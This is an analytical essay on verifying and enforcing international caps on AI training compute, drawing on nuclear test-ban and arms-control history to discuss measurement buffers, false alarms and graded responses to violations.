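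An earlier proposal, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), tried to avoid the classification problem. It suggested that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for anything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. Auditors would then not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little by passing off other research as safety work if its competitors could read it.

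A limit on the share of chips used for capabilities research also lets the total amount of that research grow. Suppose a company uses 66,000 of its 100,000 H100s for this research. A 15% cap would cut this to 15,000, but the company could get back to 66,000 by expanding to 440,000 chips. Even 15,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times what Scher and colleagues would allow, in 19 days. An agreement between states would therefore need to limit the number of chips as well, or the country that could buy the most would keep the largest research programme.

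Larsen and Dean designed the plan for companies, and it would be harder to use between the United States and China. An auditor has to see what every job on a company's chips is for, including work for customers, and neither government is likely to show the other a log of everything its computers do. Inspectors enforcing a cap on single runs also need to look inside data centres, but they can concentrate on the largest jobs.

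## How much room should a limit leave for error?

Whether an agreement has one tier or several, developers will sometimes use more compute than they planned, and inspectors will sometimes get the total wrong. A buffer zone can keep these mistakes from leading to accusations. Negotiators can put it below the limit, above it, or on both sides.

### Planning ceilings and alarm levels

If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, developers might have to keep every run under a planning ceiling of 8 × 10^24, so that a run that goes on slightly too long still finishes within the limit. Inspectors might also set an alarm level above the limit and report a breach only if their estimate exceeds 1.3 × 10^25, because a lower estimate could easily come from a run that complied.

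The planning ceiling mainly guards against real overshoots, which a developer can reduce by tracking its compute use carefully. The alarm level guards against measurement errors, which the developer cannot control. But both buffers affect the chance of a false alarm, which depends on the total gap between the developer's actual compute use and the alarm level, so a wider buffer on one side of the cap allows a narrower one on the other.

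To work out that distance, suppose that inspectors' errors are proportional to the size of the run:

reading = true compute × e^(σZ)

Here Z is a random number drawn from the standard bell curve, and σ (sigma) sets the typical size of the error. This log-normal error suits compute because inspectors would often have to multiply several uncertain quantities, such as the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. If σ is 0.2, about two-thirds of readings fall between 82% and 122% of the true total.

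Z is above 2.33 only 1% of the time. A developer that accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm can therefore use up to:

highest safe total = alarm level ÷ e^(2.33σ)

When σ is 0.2, the divisor is 1.59, so the developer must plan to use no more than 63% of the alarm level. The table applies the formula to a cap of 10^25 FLOP, first with the alarm level set at the cap and then with it set high enough for developers to use the whole cap. The last column shows the size of run that would trigger an alarm at the higher level nine times in ten.

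| σ | 95% of readings are within a factor of | Highest safe total, alarm at the cap | Alarm level that makes the whole cap safe to use | Run caught nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.59 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 0.354 | 2 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.28 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

If inspectors can be wrong by a factor of two, honest developers must either give up more than half of their allowance or accept that a cheat could use three times the cap and often escape notice. Negotiators could also split the buffer between a planning ceiling below the cap and an alarm level above it. With σ at 0.2, a ceiling of 7.9 × 10^24 and an alarm level of 1.26 × 10^25 give the same 1% chance of a false alarm.

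All these values of σ are assumptions, since nobody has yet inspected training runs under a treaty. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that electricity readings constrain compute only weakly, so σ could be large if inspectors had nothing else. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it is least reliable for the rare, large errors that cause false alarms.

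If a country carries out twenty runs a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. To bring the yearly chance down to 1% when σ is 0.2, the country would have to keep each run below about 52% of the alarm level.

This assumes that the errors are independent. But if inspectors overestimate the speed of a country's chips by 20%, every reading will be 20% too high, on top of the random error. A developer at 63% of the alarm level then has an 8% chance of a false alarm on each run, and an 81% chance of at least one in a year of twenty runs. Because of a similar mistake, the United States spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

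### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007) writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations had left the number blank in their draft. In the fullest history of the treaty, *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. American officials thought they could monitor any of these limits from outside the Soviet Union, so measurement probably had little influence on the choice.

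Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. In an example from the Nuclear Museum, a bomb expected to produce 145 kilotons might turn out to be more powerful. Soviet officials raised this problem in the spring of 1974 and suggested an understanding about "mistakes". Under the resulting understanding, reproduced in FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

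People who worked on the treaty called this the "whoops" clause. It did not define "slight", and it covered only real overshoots, in which a bomb was stronger than its designers had predicted. The two governments never agreed on how far above 150 kilotons a reading had to be before it counted as evidence of a breach.

### Why Soviet tests looked too large

American analysts estimated Soviet yields from the strength of the seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A bomb in Kazakhstan therefore looked bigger than the same bomb in Nevada. The analysts knew about the problem from a 1965 explosion in Alaska, for which the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons when the actual yield was 80.

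When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made missed violations less likely but false alarms more likely.

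To address this, the treaty required each side to tell the other the yields of two tests at each of its testing areas, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only once the treaty was ratified, and the Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two sides did not exchange the data until 1988.

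Meanwhile, the accusations became public. In a report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), the administration conceded that the evidence was ambiguous and that it had reached no definitive conclusion, but still found a "likely violation". In the same finding, it mentioned the allowance for one or two slight breaches a year. It repeated the charge for years. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) called the claims of cheating incorrect and blamed them on a failure to account properly for geology.

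The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reached a similar view in 1988. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and about as many American tests did when analysts estimated them in the same way. Random error would produce roughly this result. If a country tested twenty bombs at exactly 150 kilotons and the measurements had a factor-of-two error, there would be a 92% chance that at least one bomb would be measured at 225 kilotons or more.

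The office compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but write a ticket above 65. By that standard, it thought a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would show a likely violation. That level looks too low for the methods of the time. With a factor-of-two error, a bomb exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would read above 185 more than a quarter of the time. With a factor of 1.3, which the office thought calibration could achieve, it would do so about 6% of the time.

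Better statistics might not have stopped the accusations. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own monitoring stations near the Soviet test site, so he was not a neutral source. But a former Pentagon official also wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed the arguments over measurement because they helped stave off demands for a complete ban. A buffer protects against honest mistakes but does little against a government that wants to find a violation.

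The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX, in which a shock wave crushes a cable in a hole beside the bomb. In 1988 it invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to watch CORRTEX used on an American test. The cables gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The test may well have complied with the treaty, as the State Department announced.

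The two governments agreed in June 1990 on a new protocol, which provided for measurements like these at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections at tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty came into force on 11 December, about seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for their compute cap and argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague wording. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit did prevent an argument about what counted as a large test, but the United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about how large the tests had been. The dispute delayed ratification and added to mistrust, although neither government abandoned the limit over it.

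States could avoid part of this problem by testing inspectors' estimates before a compute cap takes effect. A developer would run several jobs of known size, and inspectors would estimate each job's total compute without being told it. This would expose shared errors, such as a wrong assumption about a chip's speed, and let the parties replace the assumed σ with a measured one. The tests would have to use the same kinds of chips and workloads inspectors expect to see later, and be repeated when new chips arrive.

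### Planned excesses in Europe

A limit can also allow an excess that everyone knows about beforehand. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) set a ceiling on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in each country, including those of foreign armies. Countries sometimes need to host more for an exercise or a crisis, so the agreement let most of them exceed their ceilings temporarily.

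| | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temporary excess | 153 | 241 | 140 |
| Excess in exceptional circumstances | 459 | 723 | 420 |

A country that used this allowance had to explain itself to the other parties. If an exercise kept it above its ceiling for more than 42 days, the exercise became a "temporary deployment", and the country had to send an update every two months until the excess ended. A deployment above the levels in the first row of the table would lead to a conference of all the parties. Exercises and deployments counted toward the same allowance, so a country could not use it twice by calling some troops an exercise and others a deployment.

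The agreement set no deadline for ending an excess, and the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* notes that it did not define "temporary". A country could in principle have stayed above its ceiling for years by sending a report every two months. The agreement never came into force, so no one learned whether any country would do this. According to the Kyiv Post, NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia showed that it was complying with the new limits. The agreement is therefore evidence that rival states can agree on such rules, but not that the rules work.

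The European approach would fit limits on cluster size better than a cap on training compute, because extra chips can be removed, as tanks can be withdrawn after an exercise, but compute already used in training can't be taken back. For example, a hospital replacing its 16 H100s might briefly have 32 in the building, which is above the limit for an unmonitored site in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under the European approach, it could give notice, keep the new chips switched off until the old ones left, and be back under the limit within a week.

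### Does a tolerated excess become the new limit?

If the cap is 10^25 FLOP but inspectors ignore readings below 1.59 × 10^25, developers may treat the higher figure as the cap. The other parties would then lose some of the time the cap was supposed to give them. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, 59% more compute is equivalent to about three months of progress in those methods. Other governments would also learn of a violation later. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would take about 41 hours to get from the cap to the higher figure, and one with 10,000 would take 17 days.

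However, developers could not safely use the whole margin, because the alarm level applies to the compute that inspectors measure. With σ at 0.2, a run of 1.59 × 10^25 FLOP would set off the alarm half the time. A run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would do so 16% of the time, and a developer that did five such runs would have a 57% chance of setting off the alarm at least once.

The Office of Technology Assessment used the same reasoning against Pentagon witnesses who had told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000. A cheat can exploit only systematic error, for instance if it knows that inspectors always underestimate its chips by 20%. Developers could also exploit an alarm level that stayed the same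 while measurements improved, so the margin should shrink as σ does.

A modest excess may not matter much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that small differences in compute tend to go with small differences in performance. Negotiators who could not accept a run of 1.59 × 10^25 should choose a lower cap. They could make 10^25 the alarm level and tell developers to stay below 6.3 × 10^24. This would also make the more memorable number the point at which governments have to act together.

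If the parties still feared that developers would use up the margin, they could keep its size secret, as police forces often do with the margin they allow on speed limits. This looks impractical between the United States and China. Both would oversee the inspectorate in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so neither could hide the margin from the other, and each might tell its own developers. Secrecy also makes accusations harder to check. The United States classified the exact constants in its seismic formula, so outsiders could not reproduce its estimates of Soviet tests.

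A more useful rule would require a developer to notify the inspectorate as soon as its own count passed the planning ceiling. With 100,000 H100s, it would take only 14 hours to get from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, so the notice would have to be nearly automatic. Honest developers would have a record of reporting their mistakes, and an unreported excess would look worse. But the rule wouldn't help a developer that stayed within the limit and was wrongly measured as over it, because it would have had nothing to report.

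Allowing time to correct an excess worked well for Iran's heavy water, which Iran could ship abroad. The closest equivalent for a training run is to stop it, delete the latest version of the model and go back to a copy saved before the run crossed the cap, but inspectors could not be certain that every later copy had been deleted. The run would have to stop before the correction period began, because a large cluster could add more than twice the cap in a week. Scher and colleagues already require a party that discovers a run over the limit to report it, halt it and get approval before resuming, but their article on training allows no margin of error.

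The margin should also apply only once to each model. If each round of further training came with a new 10% allowance, five rounds could take a model from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement could require a developer that overshot by 10% to plan its next run 10% lower, which would remove some of the benefit of overshooting without anyone having to prove intent.

Inspectors can detect repeated small excesses by averaging their readings. If σ is 0.2 and the errors are independent, the average of twenty readings has an error of about 0.045. A country whose runs were all exactly at the cap would have an average reading above 1.11 × 10^25 only 1% of the time, while the average for a country that always used 1.3 × 10^25 would almost certainly be above that figure. Researchers who similarly studied the whole distribution of Soviet tests concluded that the yields were consistent with a 150-kiloton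 limit, even though several individual readings were above it.

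## Can a graded set of responses contain a violation?

However wide the buffer is, inspectors will eventually report a run above the cap, and governments will have to respond. An escalation ladder would let them start with a question and keep sanctions or force in reserve.

### Ladders for rivals and for villages

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the ladder famous in *On Escalation* (1965). His version had 44 rungs, rising from an "ostensible crisis", in which a government hints that a dispute could become serious, to "spasm or insensate war". More than twenty rungs lay above the first deliberate use of a nuclear weapon.

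Kahn meant the ladder as a list of options rather than a forecast, so a state could skip rungs, stop on one or climb back down. He also marked six thresholds, such as the one between conventional and nuclear war, where both sides would notice that the conflict had changed in kind. His ladder therefore still relied on bright lines like Schelling's, but it had several in sequence, so a state that crossed one still had reason to respect the next.

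Kahn described how enemies might keep a conflict limited. Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics, studied how people get each other to obey rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations, and in some cases for centuries. The lasting ones usually had graduated sanctions, with small penalties for first or minor offences and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught someone cutting wood out of season could demand cash and saké on the spot, while the worst offenders risked banishment.

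Ostrom thought a small penalty was often enough because most villagers were willing to obey as long as others did. The penalty reminded the offender of the rule and showed everyone else that somebody was watching. A heavy fine on someone who broke the rule in an emergency might only cause resentment.

A compute agreement would share some of these conditions, since a few parties would deal with each other for years and watch each other closely. But a lenient first response is much riskier if a single oversized training run could produce a catastrophe, whereas a village can survive one family's extra cow. The United States and China also cannot expel each other from AI development the way a village can banish a family.

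### The escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed a graded response to countries that built too many ships. It limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept those limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, therefore allowed any of the three limited powers to exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country not bound by them threatened its security. That power had to announce how much more it needed and why, and the other two could then make proportionate increases.

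Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit, citing construction elsewhere. That entitled the United States to another 40,000 tons and Japan, which had a lower limit, to about 28,000. The clause worked as intended, but by then it hardly mattered because Japan had already walked out of talks on a replacement treaty and the limits expired at the end of the year.

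A second London treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and had its own escalator clause. In February 1938, after reports that Japan was building larger ships, the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan refused. The three governments then invoked the clause, consulted each other and in June raised their limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937.

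The clause let the three governments respond to Japan while keeping their limits towards each other. It did not restrain Japan, and the three governments had to guess the size of the ship they were matching because they had no inspectors in Japanese shipyards.

Letting countries match a rival suits weapons that matter mainly in relation to what the rival has. It would help with compute if governments feared only falling behind. If they fear that a sufficiently large model could escape human control, letting everyone train one increases that risk. The other graded responses therefore have to take something away from the violator instead of allowing everyone else more compute.

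### Responses in the AI proposals

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any member can raise a concern about another. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The complainant can then ask the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, for a challenge inspection of the suspected site. If the council agrees, the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

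This ladder of responses would work against a smaller country but not against the United States or China, which have the most compute. The council decides on each step by consensus, and the articles don't require an accused member to stand aside, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft borrows its challenge inspections, handles this better. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. A council of two could not copy the rule unchanged, because the accuser would decide alone. The rule is also untested, since no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

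Any member with credible evidence may take necessary and proportionate protective actions without the council's approval, and the council reviews them afterwards. Members should first try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. But after a 20% overrun, a government could cite the draft's presumption that unauthorised training is aimed at superintelligence, declare an emergency and go straight to sabotage. Members promise not to retaliate against justified protective actions, but a country whose data centre has been bombed would probably not accept that the attack was justified.

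In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring a rival's bid for AI dominance without a treaty. Each power could disrupt the other's most threatening projects, with responses escalating from spying and covert sabotage to open attacks on infrastructure. They wanted both sides to understand this sequence beforehand. Unlike the draft treaty, their proposal has no joint inspectorate to establish what happened. A government would act on its own intelligence about what the rival was building, so a false alarm could lead to sabotage before the accused could answer.

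The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. Its recommended course, Plan A, depends on "mutually assured compute destruction". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained the purpose in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The world would keep adding chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be much faster than the old one. Each country would therefore be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The chips might also have kill switches under the rival's control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like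 Plan A will happen at 5–20%.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that this threat would work. It calculates from the project's figures that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase made an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year with the original amount of compute would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government would have to detect the violation and destroy the violator's computers within that time. Meanwhile, the violator could copy its model elsewhere, disable the kill switches or send troops to defend the data centres.

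Forethought worries most that leaders would decide not to carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal and China responded, both countries would lose their new data centres. To stop the violator from rebuilding, they might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Older chips in storage would survive, and the United States would hold most of those. On these figures, carrying out the threat in 2040 would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to about a tenth. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about winning the race would have little reason to do it.

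Plan A also says little about what should happen before that point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives the two governments no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying each other's compute. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree. The paper argues that governments would not make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how such disputes would end. Either government might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips.

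One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that they would welcome a better design. That is a fair comparison with having no agreement, but it leaves others to specify the milder responses.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. If throttling means tighter limits on the chips China can buy, the United States could later use the same limits to punish a violation, but only if it had eased them when China joined, because a penalty already in force would give China no reason to comply. China can apply pressure too, as it showed in 2025 when it restricted exports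 of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

### A disputed 20% excess

None of these proposals names a decision-maker and a deadline for every step, so the illustrative ladder below does. It keeps the 36-hour and 24-hour periods from the draft by Scher and colleagues, but here the first deadline is for a full answer.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Head of the inspectorate | Answer within 36 hours |
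| Inspection | Head of the inspectorate | Access within 24 hours, findings 2 days later |
| Suspension of the run | Head of the inspectorate | Immediate, until a panel rules or both governments lift it |
| Proportional penalty | Panel of three technical experts | 14 days |
| Collective measures | Each government, from a list agreed beforehand | 30 days after a refusal to accept the penalty |

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and an American company is training a model on 10,000 H100s at a declared site. The inspectors calculate a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from their meters, while the company calculates 9.8 × 10^24 from its logs. Both figures would fit the same run if the inspectors assumed the chips were working at 49% of their rated speed and the company assumed 40%.

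If inspectors' readings have a typical error of 10% (σ = 0.1), the alarm level is 1.26 × 10^25. This reading is below that, so it justifies a query but not an accusation. If the company is right, there was about a 2% chance of a reading this high. Over twenty such runs, the chance of at least one would be 35%. Honest developers would face queries fairly often, so answering one has to be easy and carry no disgrace.

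The inspectorate could send its query through the AI incident channel that the United States and China set up in September, so officials could compare the figures before either government commented publicly. The two governments have disclosed little about how the channel will work. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has suggested an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat". A definition would help officials decide when to call in engineers, as for a disputed meter reading, and when to involve the presidents, as they might for an escaped AI system.

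Quiet consultation has resolved a numerical excess before. A 1972 arms agreement required the Soviet Union to dismantle old missile launchers when it replaced them with new ones on submarines. In 1976 it was late in dismantling 41 of the old launchers, and it admitted this in the joint commission that handled such questions. It promised to finish by 1 June and to begin no sea trials of more submarines with the new launchers until then. It kept both promises.

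But a channel is useless if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. In this ladder, failure to answer within 36 hours would automatically trigger an inspection.

The company's behaviour during those 36 hours is also informative. By its own count, it can train for only another 14 hours before it reaches the cap, so if the chips are still training at the deadline, the run is over the limit whichever figure is right. Suppose instead that the company halts the run at once but stands by its logs.

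**Inspection** needs no vote because inspectors already have access to declared sites. They repeat part of the training job, one of the checks that Scher and colleagues list, and measure the chips' actual speed as a percentage of their peak. If it is 40%, the dispute ends and the inspectors correct their assumption for every later run. If it is 49%, the measurement confirms a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

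**Suspension.** The inspectorate now orders the company not to resume the run or release the model, and seals the copies it can find. The company can still use the chips to serve customers. Lifting the order takes both governments or a ruling from the panel, so Washington cannot do it alone. The consensus requirement, which in the draft lets an accused state block an inspection, here keeps the suspension in place.

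**Penalty.** Each government named one member of the panel, and together they chose the third. The panel makes the company go back to a copy of the model from before the crossing and give up computing time. The excess was 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors catch about half of all excesses, cheats gain no compute on average when the panel takes back twice the excess. The company therefore hands over 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little more than nine days on its cluster, which the inspectorate could use to test models. For a second offence within three years, it would hand over four times the excess.

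**Collective measures.** The case should end there, unless the American government rejects the ruling. China could then choose from a list of measures that both governments accepted when they signed, such as suspending exports of certain materials or stopping approvals for new American training runs. Other members could join in, and the list would make it clearer to each what the others were likely to do.

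The World Trade Organization uses a similar method to keep a powerful member from vetoing a ruling, but the method works only while that member is willing to keep the institution running. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. If the loser does not comply, arbitrators decide how much the winner may retaliate. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A government can now stall a ruling by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

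### When a mild penalty becomes a price

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents arrived late to collect their children. Six centres introduced a small fine for lateness. Late arrivals there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently came to see the extra time as something they could buy.

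The compute penalty could have the same effect. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's rough estimate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the company in the example would lose computing time worth about $4 million. A company that thought 20% more compute would put it ahead of its rivals might gladly accept that loss.

Losing the model is therefore the more important part of the penalty, since a fine alone would let the company keep what it wanted. The rising multiplier also makes repeated small excesses expensive, whereas parents in Haifa paid the same fine however often they were late. Neither remedy is complete, because inspectors cannot be sure of finding every copy of the model, and the company's engineers will remember what they learned from the run.

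A government can also exploit mild responses. When Iran breached the nuclear deal in stages, several intermediate penalties would have given the other parties a way to respond to each stage, although they could not have restored the benefits Iran had lost.

Making the first response severe for everyone would be the opposite mistake. It would discourage some cheats, but it would also give honest developers a reason to hide accidents and weaken marginal deterrence. Ostrom's villages could start with mild penalties because their guards caught offenders regularly. Graded responses to compute violations would similarly depend more on good inspectors than on the exact size of the first fine.

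### Can the steps keep up with the machines?

In the example, the company stopped when the query arrived. If it had kept going at 49% of rated speed, its 10,000 chips would have added about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the four and a half days before the inspectors reported. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have added 1.9 × 10^25 and taken the run to just over three times the cap.

For a declared site, governments could solve this by requiring the run to pause immediately after a high reading, before any questions are asked. If the company had been right about the 40%, wrongly stopping its 10,000 chips for four and a half days would have wasted about $1.6 million of computing time at the institute's price, and wrongly stopping 100,000 would have wasted ten times as much. These sums are small compared with the harm from a confrontation, and an innocent developer that is nearly finished loses little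 by waiting. The members could set up a fund to compensate developers whom inspectors stopped by mistake.

Nobody can pause a hidden cluster in this way. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, six days could pass between the first complaint and the arrival of inspectors, plus however long the council takes, since it has no deadline. In six days, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would add about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of a 10^25 cap, which is unwelcome but probably not decisive. Scher and colleagues chose five days for an explanation, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and accept that even this may be too long.

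The response to serious cases could also start on a higher step, as Kahn's ladder allowed. An undeclared cluster might lead to an immediate inspection, and a government that expelled the inspectors might face collective measures the same day. Otherwise a determined violator could use the lower steps to delay. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, it raised the pressure gradually. This gave the North time to disperse its supplies and strengthen its air defences, and the North did not give in.

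The illustrative ladder takes about seven weeks to go from the query to collective measures. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a given amount of compute goes about 27% further by the end of that time, which states could tolerate. Seven weeks would be too long if AI systems had begun to improve each other as quickly as Forethought fears, with a year's progress in two weeks, because the violator would have finished before the panel met.

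A ladder therefore suits an agreement that keeps AI well short of that point. This favours a low cap and limits on the growth in chips, which Forethought would try first. It cautiously prefers to hold back hardware and let software improve slowly, since that leaves less unused computing power for a violator to exploit. However, Forethought accepts that scaling up with more chips is probably safer than relying on new methods, partly because developers can keep using large models whose written reasoning people can read.

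### When officials explain a warning away

A graded set of responses works only if someone is willing to escalate. In several of the failures that the AI Futures Project imagines for its own plan, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee or leaders approve a system because they underestimate its risks.

This happens in organisations that take safety seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, when a seal in a booster rocket failed and all seven people on board died. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, and with each safe return managers became more used to treating it as an acceptable risk. Inspectors could come to see a string of 10% and 20% excesses in the same way, especially since none did visible harm and many of the explanations they heard would be true.

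Deadlines with automatic consequences can help. If a run stays suspended until the panel clears it, an official who would rather avoid trouble cannot end the matter by doing nothing. The agreement could also require the inspectorate to publish every query and its outcome after a year or so, which would let outsiders notice patterns not visible in any single case. Publishing sooner would undermine the quiet first step. A government might still pressure the panel.

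Forethought raises the much more extreme possibility that, as unused computing power grew, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detected a violation, without human approval. This would remove the doubt about whether leaders would carry out the threat, but it would also mean that an error by the detector could start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

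Governments would do better to automate only the steps they can reverse. They can lift a mistaken pause the next morning and pay the developer for the lost time. Under Plan A, chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country to keep running, so China could pause one American data centre for a day by withholding them, even if the site had no inspectors. But China could also withhold them during a quarrel over Taiwan, so giving control of the messages to a joint inspectorate would be safer than leaving it with either government.
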